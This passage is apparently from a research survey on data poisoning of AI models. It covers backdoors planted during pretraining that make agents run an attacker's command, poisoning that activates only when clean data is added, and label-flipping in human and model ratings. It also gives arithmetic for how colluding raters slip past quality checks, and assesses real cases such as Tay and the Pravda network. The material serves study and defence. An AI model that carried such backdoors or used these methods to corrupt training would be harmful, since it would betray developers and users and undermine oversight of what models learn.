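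Researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents with clean data. They gave each agent 32 attempts at each task and counted the task as a success if any attempt produced the attacker's command. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, or about 500,000 short documents, the largest agent produced the command on 92.7 per cent of tasks when the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path. It did so on 10.5 per cent of tasks when the trigger was a rare string planted in something the agent read.

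The researchers then reduced the poison for the rare-string attack to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 per cent. This was ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues used, but only slightly more text. The agent produced the command on 1.4 per cent of tasks with the trigger and never without it. When the poisoning rate was 20 times higher, the agent produced the command on only 0.8 per cent of tasks. Hu and colleagues attribute this lower figure to chance, since they trained only one model at each rate. The result shows that a weak backdoor can form from very little poison, but it does not support 250 documents as a general threshold.

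The way the attacker writes the poison can matter more than the amount. The 92.7 per cent success rate came from declarations, documents that state the link between trigger and command as if it were a fact. Demonstrations, which show an assistant responding to the trigger in sample conversations, achieved 3.2 per cent at the same poisoning rate. With declarations and the file-path trigger, success also rose with model size, from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 per cent in the next and 92.7 per cent in the largest, although all three were trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text.

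Some attackers may want to change a model's output for all users, without a trigger. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tried to bias models towards one company over a competitor. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which short comments praising the chosen company made up 0.001 to 0.1 per cent of the tokens. They checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to a favourable sentence about that company than to the same sentence about its competitor.

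The poison clearly shifted the models towards the chosen company. At a given rate of poisoning, the shift after pretraining was roughly the same in small and large models. The largest model trained on about 20 times as much poison as the smallest, because its data set was 20 times as big. If only the number of poisoned examples mattered, the largest model should have shifted more. The rate may matter more for promoting a company than for planting a backdoor, because many ordinary pages discuss well-known companies and can counteract the poison, while hardly any contain a backdoor's trigger. But the larger models also trained on more data, so the experiment can't separate the effects of model size and data.

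Graf and colleagues also estimated that an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random web pages to get 250 comments into the training data, or about 6,300 if they could pick only pages that accept comments. In their simulation, a comment aimed at a random page had a 0.13 per cent chance of getting in, mostly because few pages have comment sections. The simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words, much shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used, so 250 of them might not be enough for a backdoor.

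The rate clearly matters when the attacker wants to make the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with otherwise identical clean ones on ordinary text. They found that the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C·ε^m

Here ε is the poisoning rate, and C and m are constants fitted to the results. Adding clean data lowers ε and so reduces the damage.

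A simple calculation gives m = 2. Training on the mixture minimises (1 − ε)E_clean + ε·E_poison, which moves the weights away from the best ones for clean data by a distance proportional to ε. At those best weights, the clean error is flat, like the bottom of a bowl, so a small move raises it in proportion to the square of the distance. Halving the poisoning rate would then cut the damage to a quarter. But the measured exponents weren't whole numbers, and they changed with model size and length of training. Halder and colleagues hypothesise that rare, extreme examples make this approximation fail in real language models.

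### When clean data makes poison stronger

Adding clean data can also make poisoning work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned fine-tuning data that had no effect until they added clean data to it.

Their main experiment resembles the one with owls and number sequences. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user with a particular first name. It answered with plain lists of numbers. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or none. A copy fine-tuned on the mixture replied in German to 72 per cent of ordinary questions that mentioned the first name, and to none that didn't.

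Longer training doesn't explain this. When the researchers trained on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps, the model never answered in German. With 20 times as many poisoned lists, it answered in German at most 4 per cent of the time. In a training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the share of German answers peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the examples were poisoned, and fell to zero when all of them were.

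Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned examples, the name and the number task always occur together, so training can link German to either. It links German to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and the link has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the task without any influence from German, which leaves the name as the only thing that predicts it. In the model, the share s of the German habit that appears when someone mentions the name is:

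s = 1 / (1 + v/n_p + v/(u + q·n_c))

The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are n_p and n_c. The value q measures how similar the clean data is to the poison, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (exactly the same kind). The constants u and v measure how hard it is to train the model to link German to the task and to the name, respectively. The researchers use u = 50 and v = 1,500 as illustrative values. With these, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give s = 0.03, and adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. With only 100 poisoned examples, s can't exceed about 0.06, however much clean data the developer adds.

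With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed at least about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor. The effect mostly depended on clean data that resembled the poison, and replacing the clean number lists with general instructions produced no German. Once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example, more clean data weakened the backdoor again.

The effect extends beyond hidden signals in numbers. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits that carried a white patch and the wrong label. The patch then fooled the classifier on 9.8 per cent of digits of other kinds, and on 60.5 per cent after they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training set. In another test, they trained Qwen3-8B only on examples of an assistant cheating on tasks, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. When that instruction was present,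 the model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 6.7 per cent of the time. The figure was 15.7 per cent when four-fifths of the training examples were honest work under a normal instruction.

Apart from the image classifier, these experiments all involved fine-tuning two small models, so they don't contradict the pretraining results. But they do mean that a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone may find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with good data.

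### What later training removes

Fendley and colleagues call an attack's ability to survive further training its persistence, and the evidence on it is mixed.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. When they continued pretraining Pythia on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, the German backdoor faded slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though every version had worked almost perfectly at first. In the Llama fine-tuning experiments where all the poison came at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

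Souly and colleagues also tried a stand-in for safety training, in which the model learned to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30 per cent, and similar training almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. But this training targeted the behaviour they had planted, and a developer usually doesn't know what an attacker has planted. They say they did not test whether backdoors survive realistic safety training.

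Ordinary safety training teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, so it may remove a backdoor that makes a model comply with them. This fits earlier research cited by Souly and colleagues, which found that in models of up to 7 billion parameters, backdoors that produced gibberish survived safety training, while those that unlocked dangerous answers mostly did not.

The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents survived a fuller sequence of clean training. In the 4-billion-parameter model with declarations and the file-path trigger, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning on instructions and tool use, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. The rate had been low straight after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents issue commands. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format, which made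 the backdoor usable. The researchers suggest that this training showed the model how to use tools without correcting the false statement about the trigger.

Instruction training was more effective against the company bias. The smallest model that Graf and colleagues trained kept about 40 per cent of the bias afterwards, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 per cent. So larger models lost more of the bias, whereas in the agent experiments larger models ended up with stronger backdoors. The difference may come from the trigger, since instruction training changes how a model answers ordinary questions but is unlikely to include the attacker's trigger. The two studies also used different models, training data and measures of success, and neither tested a model close in size to the largest commercial ones.

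## How corrupted labels and human ratings change a model

Models can tolerate many careless labelling errors, because these are scattered and partly cancel out. Far fewer deliberate errors can do much more damage if they all push the model in the same direction.

### Random errors and aimed errors

A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, learns roughly how often each label goes with each kind of input and outputs the commonest. Suppose there are K categories and careless labellers get a share e of the labels wrong, scattering their mistakes evenly over the other categories. Each wrong label then has a share of e/(K − 1), and the right label stays the commonest as long as

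e < (K − 1)/K

If there are six categories and the wrong labels are spread evenly across the five incorrect ones, the correct label stays the most common until 83 per cent of labels are wrong. Real models fail well before that limit because they are trained on too few examples of each kind for the errors to even out. If all the wrong labels go to a single category, the limit falls to 50 per cent however many categories there are, and an attacker has to reach it only in the category they are targeting.

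In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small neural network to tell six kinds of vehicle apart by sound, using about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. Dahme then relabelled 48 truck recordings (0.5 per cent of the data set) as cars. The network trained on these labels classified 95.7 per cent of the trucks in the test set as cars, averaged over three training runs. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent.

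The poisoning rate understates the scale of this attack, because the 48 recordings were about 26 per cent of all the truck recordings in the training set. If 48 errors had been spread at random across the data, only about one would have affected a truck recording.

A quarter is still well short of half. Part of the explanation is that cars were 31 times as common as trucks and sometimes sound like them. If a share f of the trucks carry the label "car", the best guess for a particular sound is "truck" only when

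R > (C/T) / (1 − 2f)

R is how many times more likely a truck is than a car to make that sound, and C/T is the number of cars per truck. With correct labels, a sound counts as a truck only if R exceeds about 31. With 26 per cent of the trucks relabelled, R has to exceed about 66, which means many sounds that used to count as trucks no longer do.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect such an attack. Trucks make up only 2.7% of the data, so misclassifying every one of them would lower overall accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. Testing each category separately would reveal the problem. Dahme also tried a backdoor, adding a small patch to the image of each relabelled sound, but the network misclassified trucks equally often with and without the patch.

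The exact figures should be treated with some caution. If the clean network had recognised most trucks and the poisoned one stopped recognising nearly all of them, accuracy should have fallen by more than two points, so the clean network may already have been bad at trucks. It wasn't very good overall, since answering "car" every time would have scored 84.4 per cent. Dahme also reports relabelling 192 trucks in one run, although the training set had only about 182.

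### How a rating reaches the chatbot

Ratings of chatbot answers have the same weakness, although they pass through an extra step, the reward model. If a share s of the raters prefers A to B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is

r(A) − r(B) = log(s/(1 − s))

When 88 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model scores A two points higher. If raters then enter one choice in ten backwards, the recorded share preferring A falls to 80 per cent and its lead to 1.4 points. The model still ranks the two answers correctly, and would do so until half the ratings were wrong.

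An attacker needs only half of the ratings that affect the behaviour they want to change, not half of all ratings. If they rate prompts containing a rare trigger, they may supply every rating for those prompts, which would turn the two-point lead into a two-point deficit.

The reinforcement learning that follows also limits how far the chatbot can stray from its earlier behaviour. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, give its ideal result as

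π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ)

where π₀ is the probability that the chatbot gave answer y to prompt x before this training, π is the probability afterwards, and τ sets how strongly training holds the chatbot to its old behaviour. With τ = 1, turning a two-point lead into a two-point deficit changes the odds between the two answers by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. But an answer that the chatbot would have given once in a million tries stays rare even then. In practice it may never come up during training, and reinforcement learning can't reward an answer that the chatbot doesn't produce.

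### How many bad ratings the attacks needed

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) was the first detailed test of a dishonest rater. The attacker in the paper both writes prompts and rates the answers, as raters did for the Anthropic data set it used. The attacker adds a secret trigger to prompts that ask for something harmful, then marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The aim is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests unless they include the trigger.

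Rando and Tramèr simulated this on about 42,500 comparisons. Poisoning 0.5 per cent of them, or 212, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the trigger was present, the share of cases in which the model gave the safer answer the higher score fell from 75 to 44 per cent. On ordinary prompts it worked as well as before. The chatbot was much harder to corrupt. It acquired the backdoor only when the attacker had poisoned about 5 per cent of the ratings, more than 2,000, or 3 per cent if all the poisoned ratings concerned a single topic. Rando and Tramèr thought that 5 per cent might be impractical for a real attacker, even though they had assumed one rater per item and no quality checks.

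Many developers have since skipped the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. This removes the step at which small amounts of poison had lost their effect. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) poisoned the same data set and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the resulting answers from 1 to 5. When they poisoned a random 0.5 per cent of the comparisons, answers to prompts with the trigger averaged 2.26 after five passes through the data. The average was 3.42 when they instead poisoned the 0.5 per cent they expected to have the most influence.

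Finding those comparisons required a copy of the model already trained on the clean ratings. An ordinary rater doesn't have one, and can't choose freely among 42,500 items. Using another model would not help much, since the most influential comparisons for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for the other two models tested. The same reservation applies to an attack, cited in *SAFER* (2025), that manipulated models by flipping 0.3 per cent of the preference labels, because those labels were also carefully selected.

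Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25 per cent of the ratings even with careful selection, which did about as much harm as flipping 50 per cent at random. Theory suggests why. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied a simplified form of DPO and looked at the gradient, the direction and size of the adjustment that training makes to the weights. Flipping one rating shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, β(ψ(A) − ψ(B)), where ψ describes each answer as a list of numbers and β is a training setting. These shifts add up. Random flips weaken what the honest ratings teach and otherwise largely cancel, while an attacker can select flips that add up to a chosen change. To hold the model at the attacker's target, the flips must cancel the pull of the honest ratings, which takes at least

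‖g‖/(2β)

flips, where ‖g‖ is the strength of that pull. More honest ratings generally mean a stronger pull, so an attacker who wants to change a chatbot's general behaviour needs more flips as the data set grows. A trigger gets around this, as in the pretraining experiments, because honest ratings hardly concern it.

Kusaka and colleagues found that attackers can reduce the number of preference labels they need to flip. When a reward model describes answers by a fairly small number of features, many different patterns of flips have the same effect on it, so the attacker can look for the pattern with the fewest flips. The method works best when there are many more comparisons than features. It also assumes that the attacker can see the whole data set, which is more likely for an intruder or a dishonest manager than for a rater.

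Ordinary users can supply poisoned ratings too, if the developer trains on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by a user who can only prompt the chatbot and vote on its answers. The user gets the chatbot to produce a false statement some of the time and votes for it whenever it appears. The researchers used this method to plant fake financial news in a model with 7 billion parameters. With 100 such votes among 10,000 honest ones, the model chose the false headline in 73 per cent of multiple-choice questions, up from 34 per cent. They suggest that the poisoned votes all shift the model in the same direction, while the honest ones concern other matters and do little to reverse the change.

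Multiple-choice questions show the model the false answer, however, and most users don't ask questions that way. When asked open questions about invented facts or fake news, the model went back to its original answers in every test with up to 5,000 votes, even when 40 per cent of them were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16 per cent of the time. It took far fewer poisoned votes to teach the model insecure programming habits, which appeared in 60 per cent of its solutions after 200 poisoned votes out of 2,000. The model had presumably seen plenty of insecure code in pretraining and only had to learn to prefer it.

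In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models and found that larger ones were not always more resistant to poisoned preference data. The relationship between the poisoning rate and its effect was log-linear, meaning that it plots as a straight line when one of the two is on a logarithmic scale.

Each flip has a fixed effect in simplified DPO, so a developer can also work out beforehand which comparisons would do the most damage if flipped. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai propose removing or down-weighting the K comparisons with the greatest potential impact, without trying to identify the ones an attacker changed. This limits the worst-case damage, but it also discards honest ratings that may have been among the most informative, and the developer has to guess K.

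### Test questions, agreement and trust scores

Labelling companies built their quality controls mainly to catch careless workers. Appen, a large labelling company, lets clients turn some of the items in a job into test questions with known answers. According to Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*, workers can face a quiz before they start and more test questions hidden among the real work. Appen's *Quality Management* explains that the company removes workers from a job if their accuracy falls below the client's threshold, and leaves their answers out of the results. *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, an engineering blog post from Qure.ai, describes a similar system with three hidden tests in each batch of 30 recordings.

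Such tests are very good at catching people who guess. Someone choosing at random between two answers has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting 24 out of 30 test questions right. The tests are much worse at catching a saboteur who mislabels only one kind of item. If that kind makes up 2 per cent of both the work and the tests, the saboteur can expect to miss fewer than one of the 30 questions and will look like an excellent worker. To catch them, the client has to write extra test questions about the kind of item the saboteur is targeting.

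Workers who share the questions they have seen may also be able to identify the test questions, because a test question goes to many workers while an ordinary item goes to only a few. Checco, Bates and Demartini examined attacks on this kind of test in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites their work as evidence that collusion can defeat it. Appen's clients can choose not to show workers the correct answers, or even which questions were tests, partly to stop them from sharing this information.

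For items that several workers label, Appen's *How to Calculate a Confidence Score* describes a vote in which each worker's answer counts in proportion to a trust score:

confidence in an answer = total trust of the workers who gave it / total trust of all who answered

In Appen's example, eight people choose between three answers. Those who chose the winning answer have a combined trust score of 4.47, out of 7.25 for all eight, so the answer's confidence score is 0.62. This weighting reduces the influence of careless workers, but not of a saboteur who answers the test questions correctly. The saboteur's votes get full weight, which may be slightly more than an honest but tired worker's votes get.

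Agreement is hardest to interpret for preference data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that raters were often inconsistent, and that their inconsistencies leaned in particular directions. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority view of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A company that removes outliers to stop an attack could therefore change its data more than most attackers would.

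A client can also check some items itself. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) develops a theory of how to find the best items in a collection when most raters may be unreliable, or may be colluding with full knowledge of what the honest raters do. The method uses a small number of the client's own judgements as a reference point that the colluders don't control.

### Colluders under a majority vote

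Suppose three workers label each item and the majority decides. If a share p of the workforce is colluding and the company assigns workers at random, the colluders win an item when at least two of the three are theirs. Exactly two are colluders with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³, which gives

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If 5 per cent of workers collude, they control 0.7 per cent of the labels, and if 10 per cent collude, they control 2.8 per cent. The vote therefore protects well against small groups but much less well against larger ones. To control 5 per cent of the labels, the share that Rando and Tramèr needed to affect the chatbot, colluders would have to make up about 13.5 per cent of the workforce.

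This calculation assumes that honest workers never make mistakes. If there are two possible answers and an honest worker picks the wrong one with probability e, each vote is wrong with probability q = p + (1 − p)e. In that case, q replaces p in the formula. The last column below sets e to 10 per cent.

| Share of workers colluding | Wrong labels, one worker per item | Three workers | Five workers | Three workers, with honest mistakes |
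|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 19.1% |

When honest labellers sometimes make mistakes, a colluding group of 5 per cent of labellers adds 2.9 percentage points of wrong labels to the 2.8 per cent that would occur anyway. That is four times what the group would add if honest labellers made no mistakes, because a single colluder now needs only one honest mistake to get a wrong label accepted.

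The formula also assumes that the three votes are independent, which is often untrue in a workforce. A company may send a whole batch to one office or shift. If all three workers always come from the same team and entire teams collude, the group controls a share p of the labels, the same as without a vote. If this happens for only a fifth of the items, a group with 5 per cent of the workers controls 1.6 per cent of the labels instead of 0.7 per cent. Workers who choose their own tasks can arrange to label the same items, and one person with several accounts can cast several votes.

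Honest raters can also share a bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that longer answers tend to look more helpful and that raters may prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. If colluding raters favour a long, confident falsehood, honest raters may vote for it too.

Whoever assigns rating work can exploit differences in how people rate, even if every worker is honest. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) used people's past ratings to predict who would judge which chatbot answers to be unsafe, then assigned workers based on those predictions. Everyone still rated the same number of items, and every item had the same number of raters. In one test, a model trained on these ratings flagged 72.4 per cent of new answers as unsafe, compared with 15.6 per cent under assignments that ignored past ratings. In the other tests on chatbot answers, the effect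 was only about 5 to 9 percentage points, and in one of those it could have been due to chance. Test questions and trust scores would miss this steering because every rating is sincere. In a separate task with videos, setting some of the assignments by a rule that ignored past ratings reduced the effect.

### Abuse material labelled as "a tree, cat or bag"

Falk and Brown feared that workers could be bribed or coerced, directly or through corrupt officials, into labeling descriptions of abuse as something harmless, "like a tree, cat or bag". Falk and Brown acknowledged that they knew of no such attack.

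Labels of this kind train classifiers, such as the filter that OpenAI built with labels from Kenya, rather than the language model. Poisoning that filter would let abusive text through to users, but it wouldn't teach the chatbot to write any. If a developer used the poisoned filter to clean its pretraining data, more abusive text would stay in, and the chatbot might learn from it. Mislabeled images could teach an image classifier to call other things cats. A worker sorting text for a filter usually chooses from a short list of categories, so the closest equivalent would be labeling abusive text "harmless".

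A worker who marked every clear description of abuse as harmless would probably be caught quickly. Such descriptions make easy test questions, and the worker would get them all wrong. Honest colleagues would disagree with the labels, and anyone reading a sample would notice them. A careful attacker would mislabel one narrow kind of abuse, preferably one that honest workers already find hard to judge, and label everything else correctly.

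For a rough headcount, suppose a filter is trained on 50,000 snippets, of which 1,000 concern that kind of abuse. Dahme needed to relabel about 26 per cent of the trucks, so assume the attacker needs to relabel 260 of the 1,000 snippets. If each item is randomly assigned to one worker, 26 per cent of the workforce would have to take part. If three workers vote on each item, the formula gives one third, or about 33 people in a team of 100. The attacker could need more, because Dahme's attack benefited from cars being much more common than trucks. Recruiting a third of a workforce without anyone reporting it would be difficult, at least by bribery.

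If the attackers can choose which snippets they label, the same result takes 520 votes, two for each snippet. Two people each labelling 100 snippets a day would finish in three days. The number of attackers needed therefore depends far more on who controls how work is assigned than on how many poor or vulnerable workers there are.

Someone with access to the finished labels can corrupt them without the workers' help. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a dishonest training platform that finds the comparisons on a chosen topic and swaps the preferred and rejected answers before training the reward model. A manager at a labelling firm could do something similar after the votes are in, without changing anyone's test scores. This makes the scenario with corrupt officials more plausible than the one with bribed workers, because pressuring one manager could achieve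 what would otherwise take dozens of people.

### When a model does the rating

Developers publish too little about their training to show how much rating work had shifted from people to models by 2026, but public research data gives some idea. The ratings in UltraFeedback, a collection of comparisons that Hillel and colleagues and Yang and colleagues each used in their experiments, come from GPT-4.

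Replacing human raters with a model leaves fewer people to bribe but removes the protection of independent votes. Three copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them adds little protection. An attacker who changes the rating model, or the written instructions it follows, can shift every rating at once. An attacker might also plant text in the answers to mislead the rating model, as in a prompt injection.

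People still write the rating model's instructions, label the examples used to train or check it, and settle difficult cases. Each of their labels can now influence many automatic ratings, so a few dishonest ones could do more damage than before. But a company can check a small set of human labels much more carefully than a large one. It can also rerun the rating model on old comparisons, swap the order of the answers, or get ratings from another developer's model. Similar checks would be expensive with human raters.

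## What poisoning has been observed outside the laboratory

Researchers have often poisoned their own models, but there is little public evidence of anyone else poisoning models, and many reports prove less than their headlines suggest. Evidence can establish up to four things: someone tried to poison a model, the material reached a training set, a model in public use changed because of it, and the change harmed somebody. A manifesto is enough to prove an attempt, but proving that a model changed requires tracing its behaviour to particular training data, and outsiders rarely have the access to do that.

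Lists of real-world cases often blur these differences. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for an Israeli security institute, presents four cases. One is the work on expired domains and Wikipedia by Carlini and colleagues, who poisoned only their own copy of a data set. Another is a 2018 experiment, which affected no patients, on software that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Hershkovitz also asserts that several recent incidents on public model sites have been traced to contractors working for states, but the footnote for this claim cites research papers and general surveys, not investigations of incidents.

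### Systems that learned from the public

The other two cases in the primer are real events. The older is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay was meant to pick up conversational habits from young users, and a coordinated group fed it racist abuse. Within 16 hours Tay was denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft shut it down. Microsoft confirmed the attack but, as Hershkovitz notes, never disclosed the technical weakness behind it. It is unclear, then, how much of the abuse Tay had learned and how much it was repeating at a user's request, which would not be poisoning. Most chatbots today don't change their weights during conversations, so users can't retrain one within hours by talking to it.

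Spammers have tried to poison labels on a large scale. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers were trying to skew Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Each report is a label that can influence the filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but Bursztein did not say that any had succeeded.

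In an apparent case of poisoning in 2020, someone uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a site through which security companies share suspicious files. Most of the copies wouldn't run, but several companies' products began to classify them as that ransomware. MITRE, a US research organisation, includes the case in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It treats the case as poisoning of the data behind those products, although nobody has identified the uploader or the purpose.

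### Open sabotage as protest

Some people now openly try to poison training data. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of faulty code. The project's stated aim, quoted in Futurism, is "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Five people are involved, according to Red Hot Cyber, which cites a report in *The Register*. An anonymous source claims that some of them work for large US AI companies.

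Poison Fountain's organisers drew on the finding by Souly and colleagues that a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor. But they want to make models worse in general, and that kind of damage depends on the poisoning rate. Their faulty code would therefore have to make up a noticeable share of all the code a developer collects. It is unknown how many sites have adopted the links or whether any developer has trained on the code.

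Artists have had a similar tool since January 2024. Nightshade, from a University of Chicago laboratory, changes a picture in ways that people barely notice but that cause an image generator trained on it to connect a word with the wrong object. Glaze, an earlier tool from the same laboratory, tries only to stop a model from learning to imitate an artist's style. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, so pictures treated with it have very probably entered training sets. However, the evidence that these pictures damage models comes from the inventors' own experiments, and the number of downloads doesn't show whether a commercial image generator has changed.

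A Reddit community devoted to poisoning AI gathered 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). One of its posts claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after the vice-president bit him. For some time afterwards, when people asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether Trump was dead, its AI summary gave rabies as the cause of his death. Reddit took no action against the group because it considers the posts obvious satire.

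### Falsehoods that chatbots looked up

DuckDuckGo's summary almost certainly took the rabies story from search results, although AdNews describes the model as having "absorbed" it. Developers take weeks or months to collect text, train a model and release it, so a false answer that appears soon after a page goes up, and disappears without a new model, probably came from search results rather than training.

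The timing is even clearer in a story that Schneier relays in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. A journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, based on a nonexistent championship. Google's Gemini was repeating the ranking less than 24 hours later, so training can't have been involved, despite the post's title. *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) reports that an invented cat that wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese was still appearing in Google's AI Overviews in February 2026, and training probably wasn't involved there either.

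When the timing is less clear, a tester can switch off web search and ask again. If the model still repeats the falsehood, it may have learned it in training. Lakera, a security company, lists a case from January 2025 in which instructions hidden in code comments on GitHub, a site for sharing software, reportedly poisoned a DeepSeek model fine-tuned on that code. But such comments can also affect a model that retrieves them during a search, so the poisoning remains unconfirmed until someone rules that out.

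### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of more than 190 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, and the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. Several research groups concluded that the sites were aimed mainly at AI developers' crawlers, a tactic they call "LLM grooming". NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, telling Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that someone in pro-Kremlin circles had this aim, but it doesn't establish what Pravda's operators intended.

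The best evidence that the articles are reaching training data comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training text. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in a single release, they would be 0.002 per cent of it. Graf and colleagues tested rates as low as 0.001 per cent when they biased small models towards a company, but their planted comments all promoted one simple preference, while Pravda's articles cover many subjects.

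Developers also filter the archive before training on it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded the Pravda sites, along with other domains under EU sanctions. They knew of no earlier developers who had filtered out Russian state propaganda, so others may well have trained on it.

DFRLab couldn't check whether a model had learned from Pravda, because the open model it tested, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text from before December 2023, when most of the articles didn't yet exist. It tested older propaganda instead. The model completed a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word when given its opening. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, part of a covert Russian campaign, although the archive held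 nearly 10,000 of its pages. Those pages may still have been in the training data, because models learn from far more text than they can reproduce. For most of the websites of Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, the archive stored empty pages, because the sites load their text with scripts that Common Crawl's software doesn't run.

Most of the debate about Pravda concerns what chatbots say. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) described this as an attack on training data, but quoted a passage in which NewsGuard referred to "retrieved data".

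Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute NewsGuard's figure because NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of questions, chose obscure ones and failed to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited Pravda sites, four of them to back a falsehood. Nearly all the citations came in response to questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. They conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because better sources are missing, a situation known as a data void, and not because anyone has groomed the chatbots.

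This is good evidence that ordinary users rarely see Pravda's claims. It is weaker evidence against grooming, because an attacker can choose subjects that nobody else writes about, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that some of these gaps in coverage may be artificial. Citations are also a poor sign of what a model learned in training, because it could repeat a falsehood from pretraining without citing anything.

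Later audits have produced very different figures. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports results from the think tank Demos, which asked five models about claims from a Russian front organisation. GDI deliberately picked subjects with little mainstream coverage for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre, examined answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. Greene and Shapiro generated questions about Ukraine from both propaganda and ordinary news for *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), and give the totals in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026).

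| Audit | Answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|
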